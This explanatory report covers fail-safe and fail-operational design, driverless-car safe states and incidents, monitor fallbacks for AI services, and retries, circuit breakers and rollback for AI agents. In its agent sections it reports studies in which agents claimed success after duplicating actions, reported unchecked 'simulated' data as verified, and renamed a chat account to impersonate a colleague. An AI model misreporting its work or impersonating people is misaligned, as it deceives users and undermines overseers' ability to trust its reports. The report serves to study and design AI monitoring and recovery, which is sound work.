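A fail-safe machine moves to a safe state when something goes wrong. For an industrial press, this means cutting the power and applying the brake, because a stopped press harms nobody. A fail-silent component stops sending output. On a car's internal network, a faulty computer that keeps sending wrong wheel speeds can cause the brakes to respond incorrectly. If it goes silent, the other computers can detect the missing heartbeat signal and switch to another source.

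A fail-operational system keeps delivering the necessary service after a fault, as an aircraft must in flight. A system that degrades gracefully continues with reduced performance. For example, a car that has lost its long-range radar might slow down and keep to its lane.

Gleirscher and Kugele count fail-silent and fail-operational designs as two forms of fail-safe design, while many engineers reserve "fail-safe" for systems that shut down. Fail-silent parts can also make up a fail-operational system, as when one flight computer takes over after another stops. Shutting down made sense for a single inertial unit on Ariane 5, but not for the rocket as a whole.

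Even a system that only has to stop must keep working for a while. A car travelling at 30 m/s that brakes gently, at 2 m/s², needs 15 seconds and 225 metres to stop. Its steering, brakes and some of its sensors have to keep working for at least that long after the fault.

### Interlocks and loss of power

An interlock prevents a dangerous combination of conditions, such as a press motor running while the guard is open. Designers often make such circuits de-energise-to-trip, meaning the machine runs only while a current flows. A cut wire or a dead power supply therefore stops the machine, just as a deliberate stop would.

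Cutting the power is a safe response to a fault only if the machine is safe without power. If sprinkler valves opened whenever they lost power, every power cut would flood the building. Designers can instead use valves that need power to open, but then a broken wire can disable them without anyone noticing, so something has to monitor the wire.

*Designing Functional Safety Systems* (Rauhamäki, 2017) includes patterns for software interlocks and for machines that are safe without power. Another pattern checks that a command has had the intended effect in the physical world. For instance, after sending a stop command to a press, a controller can use a speed sensor to confirm that the press is no longer moving.

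### Working out the safe state

Engineers derive a safe state from a hazard analysis, which lists the ways a system could hurt someone and estimates how likely and how severe each would be. They then compare the conditions the system could move to after a fault by the risk of reaching each one and of staying in it.

Suppose a fault means that a driverless car in the lane next to the hard shoulder cannot finish its trip. The table gives invented numbers of collisions per 10,000 such faults:

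| Response | Motorway | Motorway, side sensors lost | Quiet street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Pull over and stop | 10 | 300 | 2 |
| Drive on slowly to the next exit or turning | 20 | 60 | 5 |

Each situation has a different best response. A full analysis would also weigh severity, since a collision on a motorway is more likely to kill someone. The car also has to identify which situation it is in. If it has lost its side sensors without detecting the loss, it will pull over, which carries five times the risk of driving on slowly.

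Designers often arrange the responses as a series of increasingly degraded modes. A car might go from normal driving to slow driving without lane changes, then to pulling over, and finally to stopping where it is. It switches to a lower mode when it loses something its current mode requires, and it skips any mode it can no longer carry out. The lowest mode should depend on as few working parts as possible, because the car will need it when the most parts have failed.

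### The minimal risk condition

In automated driving, the safe state is usually called the minimal risk condition. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss when a trip cannot continue. The reason might be a mechanical breakdown, a driving system failure, or a human driver who does not respond to a request to take over.

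Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite its name, a "minimal risk condition" only has to lower the risk, not make it as low as possible. The term is defined in SAE J3016, the document that sets out the levels of driving automation, and Koopman adds that J3016 expressly excludes safety from its scope.

The definition also leaves open whether a stop in a live traffic lane counts. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published a proposal to split the term in two. The attainable condition is the best the car can reach with whatever still works. The expected condition is the best that a fully working driving system could achieve in the same vehicle and surroundings. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, both may be a stop in the lane. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the attainable condition may still be a stop in the lane, but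 the expected one is a stop on the shoulder, so the driving system has failed.

According to the proposal, levels 3 and 4 of automation become the same without this distinction. At level 3, a person must be ready to take over, while at level 4 the system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. If any stop counts as a minimal risk condition, a car that halts in its lane when nobody takes over qualifies as level 4.

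The proposal's minimum standard would require the car to stop outside active lanes unless the vehicle or its surroundings prevent this. That is sensible after most faults, but pulling over can be the wrong response after a collision. A person trapped under the car would presumably fall under the exception, but the car would have to detect the person first.

Regulators face the same ambiguity. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Two months earlier, SAE had commented on the draft's rules for reporting failures to reach a "mitigated risk condition". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE said that the draft required no report when a vehicle reached that condition in an unsafe place, and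 that it did not define an unsafe place. Statistics based on such reports would miss some stops in unsafe places.

### The Cruise pull-over

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit the pedestrian at about 30 km/h and ran over them. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, then started moving again about a twentieth of a second later.

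Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a collision between a Cruise car and a pedestrian. After a collision, part of the car's software chose whether to pull over or stay put, based on factors such as the location and apparent severity of the impact. It classified this impact as a side collision and ordered the car to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

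Koopman notes that investigators found no hardware or software failure. The car detected something in its path and braked for it, but lost track of the pedestrian. Its own body blocked much of the lidar's view of the area around the impact. A side camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, and the software detected them briefly but never classified or tracked them. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over.

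A much cruder check, for wheel slip, ended the manoeuvre. The trapped pedestrian's resistance made a wheel spin, and the car entered a degraded mode that brought it to a halt 8.8 seconds after the impact. It might otherwise have continued for up to 30 metres. The check could detect that the car was not moving as commanded without any information about pedestrians. To choose correctly between pulling over and staying put, the car needed an accurate account of the collision, which it did not have.

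Koopman suspects that public criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic influenced the design. He recommends that after any collision the car wait briefly for remote assistance and not move until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath it.

Cruise recalled 950 units of the software and changed it so that the car would have stayed where it was. The company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen every 10 million to 100 million miles. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, they would reach the lower figure in about 15 weeks.

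### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff and wait for a reply before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog.

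Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the state's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, though some of these had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5.55 p.m.

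*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives a less reassuring account. It lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew heading to an active fire. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold.

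Suspending the service did not immediately clear the streets, because cars already on the road still had to park or return to a depot. The largest number of reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension, though SFMTA acknowledges that its records cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had moved its cars by hand, while the city had records of at least four.

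Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose remote staff can answer 200 requests an hour and usually receive 100. If a power cut raises requests to 500 an hour, the backlog grows by 300 an hour. After ten minutes, 50 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait 15 minutes.

The staff in this example could handle twice the normal load, which is enough when cars need help for unrelated reasons. A power cut makes many cars need help at once, much as a common cause can disable several redundant channels. A hazard analysis of one car waiting at one junction would miss this, because the danger comes from many cars stopping together.

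On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred of Baidu's driverless cars froze at the same time in Wuhan, some on elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). A suspected system failure triggered safety stops, according to Caixin Global (2026). Police reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of other vehicles running into the stationary cars.

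### When to leave a safe state

The Cruise car left its safe state too readily, and the Waymo cars stayed in theirs too long. A rule for leaving a safe state has to specify what evidence is enough to restart and what the system should do if permission never comes.

Closing the guard on a press should not restart the motor, because someone could still be inside. The operator has to push a separate start button. Similarly, the neural-network rover built by Nesti and colleagues needed a person's permission to drive again after a safety stop. Cruise's software, by contrast, moved the car without requiring new evidence about the pedestrian.

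Requiring a system to wait for permission is safe only while waiting is safe. A car stopped at a dark junction could have a time limit, after which it would pull out of the way if it had not been in a collision and could detect that the path was clear. Without such a limit, a pause meant to be temporary can block the road for a long time.

Waymo can now mark an area as having a power cut, which gives cars there more context, so they ask for help less often. A sudden rise in requests also triggers an internal alert. Rules announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) require companies to respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds and to direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official request.

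Stationary cars remained a problem in November 2026, when Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

In the same month, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles for nearly the opposite fault. They had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One car had tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). These faults may be unrelated to the changes after the power cut, but any change that makes cars wait less needs testing in situations where they should wait.

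### What an AI service can do instead of answering

When a monitor flags a language model's answer, the service can refuse, return a default, hand the case to a person or switch to a more restricted model. Refusing causes the operator little trouble, and it is harmless if the user wanted a poem. But it can be dangerous if a parent is asking whether the tablets a child has swallowed are poisonous.

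The monitor in the earlier worked example raised 575 alarms per 10,000 answers, of which 80 were genuine. Let H be the harm of a wrong answer and h the harm of no answer. Refusing to give any of the 575 flagged answers does 575h of harm, while letting them all through does 80H. Refusal is therefore better only if a wrong answer does more than about seven times as much harm as no answer. That may well be true of a request for legal advice that can wait until morning, but it is much harder to claim for the swallowed tablets, where a delay could also be fatal.

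A default is a result that designers prepare in advance. For the parent, a fixed reply with the number of a poison helpline is far better than a bare refusal. But a default must suit every case that triggers it, and other programs must be able to distinguish it from a real result. If a fraud detector times out and the software fills in a risk score of zero, the payment system will treat an unchecked payment as a safe one.

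Handing over to a person takes time. If a driver needs ten seconds to understand the traffic, a car at 30 m/s travels 300 metres before the driver is ready, and the automated system has to drive safely throughout. In a chat service, the person has to read the conversation before answering, and many cases may arrive together, as they did in San Francisco. The person may also be worse at the task than the monitor, as Anthropic's testers were at spotting dangerous commands.

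If the main model is overloaded, a smaller fallback model may give adequate answers to simple questions. But if an alarm concerns a dangerous request, sending that request to a model with weaker safeguards could make matters worse. A smaller language model is also not the verified fallback that the Simplex architecture requires, and it may repeat the main model's mistakes. Restricting what the main model can do is easier to verify. For example, a service can withdraw permission to send emails or change files and still let the model read and answer.

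*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a language model in a process plant has a conventional fallback. The model proposes ways to reach a safe operating mode without shutting the plant down, such as reducing throughput when a cooling system is at its limit. A separate program checks each proposal against the plant's rules or in a simulation and returns the reasons for any rejection so that the model can try again. After a fixed number of failed attempts, an engineered safety fallback takes over.

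The plant has to remain safe during those attempts. Suppose a reactor will reach a dangerous temperature in 90 seconds, the fallback needs 30 seconds to work, and each attempt takes 20 seconds. The model then has time for at most three attempts. Vyas and colleagues advise against using a language model where the plant needs a response within milliseconds. Their tutorial describes the design and provides two simulated plants for testing it, but reports no performance figures.

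### An agent halfway through a task

Stopping an agent partway through a series of changes may leave things worse than finishing or never starting. Suppose an agent is moving an online shop to a new payment provider. It disconnects the old provider, uploads and tests the settings for the new one, and then connects the new one. If a monitor halts the agent after the first step, customers cannot pay until someone completes the job.

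Reordering the steps removes most of the danger. The agent can set up and test the new provider while the old one is still running, then switch over in a single step. The shop can still take payments wherever the agent stops. If no such order exists, designers can mark safe stopping points in advance and let the agent begin a risky stretch only if it has enough time, budget and permissions to reach the next stopping point. The agent can also undo the completed steps if its tools allow it.

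Step limits need the same care. A limit of 80 steps halts the agent at step 80 even if the shop is offline at that moment. An earlier limit, at step 70 for example, could stop the agent from starting new tasks and leave it ten steps to reach a safe stopping point.

The right response also depends on what triggered the alarm. If the agent is sending customers' data to a stranger, the monitor should halt it immediately, even if the shop loses some sales. If the agent is merely slow or repeating itself, letting it finish the switch under supervision may do less harm than halting it.

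Any cleanup step after an alarm is a new action and needs its own check. The Cruise car took such a step when it pulled over after misjudging what had just happened. Similarly, an agent that wrongly attributes a failed command to a full disk might delete files to make room.

A read-only mode is often a reasonable compromise, because the agent can still inspect the system and explain what it has done while a person decides how to proceed. But an agent whose mistake caused the alarm may also explain its actions incorrectly. The program that runs its tools should therefore keep a separate record of the completed steps, much as Vyas and colleagues log every proposal with the checker's verdict and the outcome.

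## Do retries, circuit breakers and rollback work for AI agents?

Retries, circuit breakers and rollback work well for failures that produce an error or a timeout, and poorly for failures that look like normal results. Repeating a request or returning to an earlier state is also safe only under conditions that agents often violate. The patterns come from distributed software, where programs on different computers call one another over a network. An agent that calls tools and model providers has many of the same problems.

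### Five patterns and what they assume

A retry repeats a failed request in case the fault was temporary. Many clients retrying at once can overload a service that has just recovered. Clients therefore usually double their waiting time after each failure and add a random amount, called jitter, so that they do not all retry at the same moment.

A circuit breaker stops calls to a failing service. While the breaker is closed, calls go through. If enough of them fail, it opens, and callers immediately get an error or a fallback answer. After a cool-down, it becomes half-open and lets one trial call through. The breaker closes if that call succeeds and opens again if it fails.

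*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) uses a circuit breaker with a limit of five failures in 30 seconds and a cool-down of 30 seconds. Suppose a search tool hangs for ten minutes, a request arrives every three seconds, and callers give up after 30 seconds. Without a breaker, all 200 requests wait the full 30 seconds. With this breaker, only about 24 do.

A bulkhead gives each part of a system its own share of memory, connections or permitted requests, so a slow tool can use up only its own share. The name comes from the walls that divide a ship's hull into compartments.

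Checkpoint and rollback means saving the system's state at intervals and returning to a saved state after an error, as a recovery block does. Some steps cannot be rolled back, so compensation offsets them with a further action. For example, if a travel program books a flight and then finds no hotel, it cancels the flight.

Retries and circuit breakers depend on failures producing a detectable signal. Retries also depend on the repeated request being the same as the original, so that the service can recognise it or safely carry it out twice. Rollback depends on the saved state being correct and including everything that needs restoring.

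In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) explain how agents break these assumptions. A language model writes each request anew, so a retry may differ from the original. An entry in an agent's memory can be unchanged since the agent stored it and still be false. Restoring the agent's state does not reverse its changes to outside systems.

### Overload and failover between providers

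An application can fail over to a second model provider when the first stops responding. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *CONTINUITYBENCH*, tested this with up to 100 conversations at once. They work for Metriqual, a company that makes failover software.

During development, 100 conversations failed over to a provider whose free tier allowed 15 requests a minute. The software retried every two seconds, so the 100 conversations could send up to 3,000 requests a minute. The provider's limit never reset, and the software eventually crashed.

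Pandey and Singh then switched to growing delays with jitter and report that this stopped the crashes. But they dropped the provider with the limit of 15 requests a minute from the final test, so that test does not show that growing delays were enough. At that limit, serving 100 callers takes almost seven minutes, while the five retries in the final settings wait at most 36 seconds in total (about 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds, plus jitter). Growing delays reduce the load on a service but add no capacity. This is equally true of conventional software, and the pattern does not need to change for agents.

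The main experiment tested whether the second provider could continue the conversation. Each of 150 invented conversations mentioned a fact at the start, such as a favourite cuisine, and asked about it at the end. The first provider always failed on that question. The second provider answered correctly in 744 of 750 failovers when the software forwarded the whole conversation, but never when it forwarded only the last message.

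The zero was inevitable because the last message did not contain the fact. The experiment is also a doubtful model of existing products, since Pandey and Singh describe one common gateway as resending the identical request, and in the format they use, every request already contains the whole conversation. The experiment does show that a failover can lose the context and still return a valid reply with a success code. A monitor that checks only for successful replies would not detect the lost context.

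An early version of the test software kept all conversation histories in one store. With 100 conversations running, the share of correct answers dropped to about 28%, because the second provider received fragments of other conversations. A bulkhead for agents therefore has to separate histories and memory as well as connections and computing power.

### Failures that look like success

Paul and Nandy collected 150 incident reports, 97 from open-source projects and 53 from companies, about systems in which at least two AI components worked together. In 51% of the incidents, the system kept producing output that passed every health check but was wrong. People took 4.2 days on average to detect these failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. The true average is probably longer, since the sample includes only incidents that somebody noticed and traced to a cause.

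At one company, a scheduled job rebuilt a search index with a new embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that software can compare meanings. The software that processed queries still used the old model. The search kept returning documents, but they were irrelevant, and a language model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days before a user complained. Retries and failover would not have helped, because no request had failed.

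Paul and Nandy propose quality gates, which check the content passing from one component to the next. One gate requires the retrieved documents to have an average similarity to the query of at least 0.62. In the incident with the index, the average fell from 0.78 to 0.41, so this gate would have triggered at once. Another gate checks whether the final answer agrees with the documents.

They tested several patterns on a system with six components. For each of 23 types of failure, they injected a fault and ran 100 trials with and without each pattern:

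| Pattern | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | Components that a failure reached | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| Separate resources (a bulkhead) | Simultaneous requests affected | 78% | 28% |
| Quality gates | Silent failures caught before they affected users | – | 73% |
| Three or more patterns | Average recovery time | 28.7 min | 8.4 min |

These gains come from a single testbed. The comparison system had only unstructured monitoring, and Paul and Nandy acknowledge that ordinary retries with growing delays would have been a stronger baseline. Even so, the comparison system recovered in under half an hour, so the testbed probably does not reproduce the slow detection that made the real silent failures last for days. Paul and Nandy also do not report a false-alarm rate for the gates.

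Most AI failures return a success code, so a circuit breaker for an AI agent has to count poor-quality outputs as failures, and false alarms from the quality check can trip it. If the check wrongly rejects 5% of good outputs and ten requests arrive every second, it will reject about 15 good outputs in 30 seconds. A breaker with a limit of five failures in that period will open although nothing is wrong. A breaker that relies on such a check should react to the share of outputs rejected rather than their number.

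Recovery code can also create silent failures. Wang and colleagues searched the records of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system of several cooperating agents. In 25 of those runs, a model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding program then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced.

### When tools keep failing

In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) tested agents with unreliable tools that used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and software. To find a realistic mix of faults, they analysed 57,240 discussions of problems and code changes in 1,774 public tool projects. In the resulting mix, 71% of faults were explicit errors, 19% were wrong or malformed results, and 10% were delays or missing replies.

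Visible errors are more common here than one might expect from the incident study. One likely reason is that people mostly file bug reports about problems they can see.

The experiment used 25 tasks, three agent frameworks and two sizes of the same open model. Faults lowered the average score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The agents still finished 420 of 450 runs, compared with 441 without faults, so an operator tracking only completion would have missed most of the damage.

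Retrying could not have prevented much of this damage, because 91% of the faults in the mix were permanent, so the tool would keep failing until somebody fixed it. A circuit breaker suits such faults better because it stops the calls, and the agent can then try another tool or report that it cannot finish the task. Iannillo and colleagues compared existing frameworks without adding breakers. After a failure, one framework usually tried a different tool, while the other two more often stopped using tools altogether.

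With faults present, the larger model did not keep a larger share of its fault-free score than the smaller one, although the data could not rule out a modest benefit from model size. The evidence that some frameworks handle faults better than others is only suggestive.

Bug reports also overrepresent permanent faults, because few people report a problem that has already gone away. Only 9 of the 1,905 injected faults were temporary or intermittent. The experiment therefore stress-tests agents with broken tools and provides almost no evidence about whether retries work after a brief interruption.

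### Repeating an action that may have worked

If a payment service charges a card but its reply gets lost, the agent sees the same timeout as if the request had never arrived. Resending the request is correct if it never arrived, but charges the customer twice if the reply was lost.

Conventional software uses an idempotency key to keep retries from repeating an action. The key is a unique label that the client attaches to a request and reuses for every retry. The service records the labels it has processed, and when one arrives again, it returns the original result.

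*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated lost replies in 12 workflows, such as renewing a subscription or changing a database. With two small open models, a rule that resent requests after any error duplicated an action in 53% of trials. Adding idempotency keys reduced this only to 45%, because three of the 12 workflows used services that recognised them. In a later test with two commercial models, the researchers made every service recognise the keys. The duplicates disappeared, and the recovery rate rose from 33% to 97% among tasks that the agent could complete when no fault occurred.

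The moment of the fault matters as much as the recovery method. The table shows recovery rates for the commercial models on four workflows in which a change could stop halfway:

| Recovery method | Fault before the change | Fault partway through | Reply lost after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resend | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Resend with a key for each call | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check first, then resend if needed | 77% | 26% | 75% |

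A plain retry works as well as any other strategy when an operation fails before changing anything. After a failure partway through, the system is in a state that the original request was not written for. In one workflow, an interrupted operation left a lock file that blocked every later attempt. Checking the system's state before retrying worked in only one of the four workflows, a cloud deployment where the agent could see that the new service already existed and move on to the next step. In the other three, the agent could not see the unfinished state or had no way to repair it.

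The study used only 12 simulated workflows, so the results may depend heavily on which ones the researchers chose. They also added the check-first method after the main study.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models in 25,930 runs and, in many of them, let the models decide how to recover. Li instructed the models to perform every action exactly once. After a lost reply, six leading models duplicated the action in only 0.5% of runs, because they checked before resending.

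The gap between 0.5% and Sah and colleagues' 53% seems to come mainly from automatic resending. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which both studies tested, duplicated actions in 66% of trials under the resending rule, but in only 14% of Li's runs when a check could reveal what had happened.

Checking fails when the original request is still in transit, because the agent finds no result and resends, and then both requests arrive. The six leading models duplicated the action in 56% of such runs. Li proves that checking alone cannot solve this problem unless the agent knows how long a request can stay in transit. Until a slow request arrives, the agent cannot distinguish it from a lost one, so an agent that always resends lost requests will also resend slow ones.

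Waiting longer helps only if delays are short and predictable. When they ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a rule that waited an hour before checking still left duplicates in 16% of runs, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes.

Keys helped much more. At first, only a billing service and one social network accepted them. Li then added them to every action that was unsafe to repeat, with these results for four models:

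| What happened | What the agent saw | Duplicates, few services with keys | Duplicates, keys everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action succeeded and the reply got lost | Timeout | 9% | 4% |
| The action succeeded but the service reported an error | Error | 21% | 6% |
| The request was still in transit | Timeout | 61% | 9% |
| The network delivered the request twice | Success | 74% | 7% |

In the last row the agent sees no failure at all, so only a key on the first request can help.

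Most of the remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key. Agents retried delayed requests with the original key 432 times, and none of these retries caused a duplicate. In two cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and the service carried out the action twice.

The program that runs the tools should therefore choose the key and store it with the intended action. Calculating the key from the request's content, as Sah and colleagues did, is risky when a model rewrites the request. If a retried email begins with "Hello" instead of "Hi", it gets a new key and the customer receives both emails. Identical requests also get the same key, so a customer who deliberately orders two identical gift cards in one task may receive only one.

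Many software libraries resend failed requests automatically. Li added a layer that did this without telling the model, so the model never saw the timeouts and could not respond to them. The share of runs in which the agent completed the task without duplicating an action dropped from 72% to 50%. Agents also reported success in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an action, so operators need the service's own records to find duplicates.

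### Rolling back an agent that believes something false

Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The language model Claude read each run in full and recorded where the fault entered, how it spread and what might have stopped it. The fault typically entered about 18% of the way through the run. Most of the faults were wrong decisions or invented facts.

In 68 runs (72%), evidence in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. The agents acted on it in only seven of them. In one run, an agent that was supposed to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

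Restoring the agents' state to the point just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restored agents would have repeated it. In the other four, the fault had spread to shared state that a local restore would not have reached.

Rollback has the same limit in conventional software, where rerunning a program gets past an elusive fault but not a solid one. A false assumption in a saved plan behaves much like a solid fault. Random variation in a model's output might still produce a better result on a second attempt, but Wang and colleagues did not rerun the agents to test this.

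An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 29 runs, but no response in any run removed the error completely. Agents typically changed their next action but kept the false belief behind the error, so the same loop returned in another form.

For an agent, rollback therefore needs an extra step that finds the false belief and removes it. For example, the system can store each fact with its source and reject any fact that has none. Wang and colleagues estimated that this check could have detected the fault in 38% of runs, and that an independent judge reading the ignored evidence could have detected it in 74%. These estimates do not show how many failures either control would prevent, and judges also make mistakes.

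No human annotators repeated the analysis. As a partial check, Wang and colleagues compared Claude's starting points with existing human labels of the decisive mistake in 88 runs, and the two were within one step in 59% of them. The labels mark something slightly different, so some disagreement is expected. The sample also contains only failed runs, which is a more serious limitation. Successful runs may also contain plenty of evidence that seems to contradict what the agents believe. If so, a monitor that flags contradictions would raise many false alarms.

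### Undoing effects outside the agent

Wang and colleagues also describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would have ended the waiting, but it would not have changed the account's name back or unsent the message.

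Rollback can cause new damage. If an agent pays a bill and then returns to a checkpoint from before the payment, it has no record of the payment and may pay again. If the new request differs slightly from the original, the payment service treats it as a separate payment. Wang and colleagues cite a security study of five agent frameworks that demonstrated this kind of double payment.

A log of outside actions, kept apart from the agent's memory, can prevent the agent from repeating those actions after a rollback. The program that runs the tools looks up each action in the log and, if it is there, returns the recorded result instead of running the action again. Another design holds outgoing messages and changes in an outbox until they pass a check. This avoids having to undo them, but it does not work if the agent needs an immediate result, such as a booking number, to continue.

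Once an agent's action has had an effect outside the system, often the only option is compensation, which means taking another action to reverse it. This requires a complete record of the steps and a suitable reversing action for each one, and the reversing action can itself fail. Some of the harm may also remain. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent refunds it, because the customer still paid twice for a time. An agent can send a correction after a mistaken email, but the recipient may already have acted on the first message.

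There is little evidence on how well agents compensate. Sah and colleagues left compensation out of their comparison because the agents had no predefined actions for reversing earlier ones, and they did not test faults that occur during compensation. In 92 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the agents never interacted with a shared or external system.

### Which patterns carry over

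*EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026), a framework for agents built on small language models, gives developers ready-made circuit breakers, bulkheads and retries with jitter. Its 13 benchmarks cover tool use, reasoning and memory, so they do not show how much these patterns help after a fault.

The evidence supports a different use for each pattern:

| Pattern | Carries over unchanged for | Needs an addition for | Fails for |
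|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with growing delays | Brief faults in requests that only read data or never reached the service | Actions that change something: a fixed key that the service recognises | Permanent faults and half-finished changes |
| Circuit breaker | Tools and providers that return errors or time out | Wrong answers with a success code: a quality check | Wrong answers that the quality check accepts |
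| Bulkhead | Memory, connections and request limits | Conversations that run side by side: separate histories | False information that one agent legitimately passes to another |
| Checkpoint and rollback | Crashes of an agent whose saved state was correct | False beliefs: a step that finds and removes them | Faults in the original task, and effects on outside systems |
| Compensation | Reversible actions with a complete record | Actions whose outcome is unknown: a check of the outside system | Actions with no adequate reversal |

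## Which patterns have AI design catalogues and safety standards adopted?

AI design catalogues and safety standards have mainly adopted three designs from dependability engineering: several models that vote, rules that limit a model's output, and a monitor that can switch to a conventional backup. The catalogues include little else from the field and use some of its terms with different meanings. The standards treat the designs more rigorously, but most standards written for AI are guidance, drafts or due for revision.

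### Counting the borrowed patterns

*Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) draws on 205 academic sources and 69 from companies, governments and other organisations. Much of it concerns governance and development, but 14 "product patterns" describe the AI system itself and the infrastructure around it. Five of these are recognisably dependability patterns. The mode switcher turns an AI component off, the multi-model decision-maker combines several models, and homogeneous redundancy duplicates a component. The continuous ethical validator is a monitor, and the ethical sandbox isolates a component from the rest of the system.

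A generous count would include two more patterns. The ethical black box is modelled on flight recorders, and the global-view auditor looks for discrepancies between what several vehicles or components perceive. The remaining seven are mostly registries, credentials and development aids.

The mode switcher entry covers several designs. In the simplest, a person takes over from the AI, as on a Baidu minibus where a staff member can switch to manual driving by braking. The entry also includes human approval of single decisions, a fallback that restores the state from before a decision, and a guard that lets the AI run only in approved conditions. A guard can react immediately but only to conditions that somebody listed, while a person can judge an unforeseen situation but needs time to understand it.

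*Design Patterns for AI-based Systems* (Heiland, Hauser and Bogner, 2023) collects 70 patterns from 51 sources. It classes 36 as traditional patterns adapted to AI and 34 as new. All nine security and safety patterns are in the new group, which makes it look as if AI developers borrowed nothing from safety engineering.

At least one of the nine patterns, Encapsulating ML Models within Rule-based Safeguards, is the older doer/checker pattern under a new name. It places a deterministic mechanism between a model's predictions and the rest of the system, because nobody can guarantee that the predictions are correct. The review may count it as new because the search terms combined AI with words such as "pattern", "design" and "architecture", but not with "safety", "redundancy" or "fault tolerance".

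Other borrowed ideas appear under different headings. In Two-Phase Predictions, a small model on the user's device answers first, and a larger one in the cloud can then add detail. Heiland and colleagues list this as a deployment pattern, but they note that the device still has a working model when the internet connection fails, which is a form of graceful degradation. Of the 70 patterns, 42 have little support because they appear in only one source. The rule-based safeguards appear in five sources, but the entry includes no example of a system that uses them.

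*Architectural tactics to achieve quality attributes of machine-learning-enabled systems* (Indykov, Strüber and Wohlrab, 2025) includes the smallest share of the dependability patterns. The review derives 16 tactics from 206 sources, but lists only two under reliability, where it also discusses safety: keeping versions of the data and involving a person. Redundancy, voting and watchdogs are all missing.

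A few of the 16 tactics do resemble dependability patterns. Data versioning lets developers return to an earlier dataset or model, much like a checkpoint. Intrusion detection monitors for attackers. Containerization, which packages a component with everything it needs to run, also separates it from other components, although Indykov and colleagues recommend it for maintenance and portability. They use real-time data monitoring as their example of a tactic in the introduction, but don't list it separately in the final list.

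Researchers have tested many more patterns on AI than these catalogues contain. This is partly because Lu and colleagues searched only up to July 2022 and the newest sources in the review by Heiland and colleagues are from the same year, while most of the experiments on agents came later. Timing is a weaker explanation for the gaps in the 2025 review. Its sources probably focus on making AI reliable mainly through data and training, whereas dependability patterns are designed for components that will sometimes fail however well they are built.

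### Familiar names, different designs

The entry for homogeneous redundancy recommends "redundant and identical" components but mistakenly cites N-version programming as a precedent, which requires separately written versions. The pattern's name is accurate, and Buckley and Fernandez use it in the same sense.

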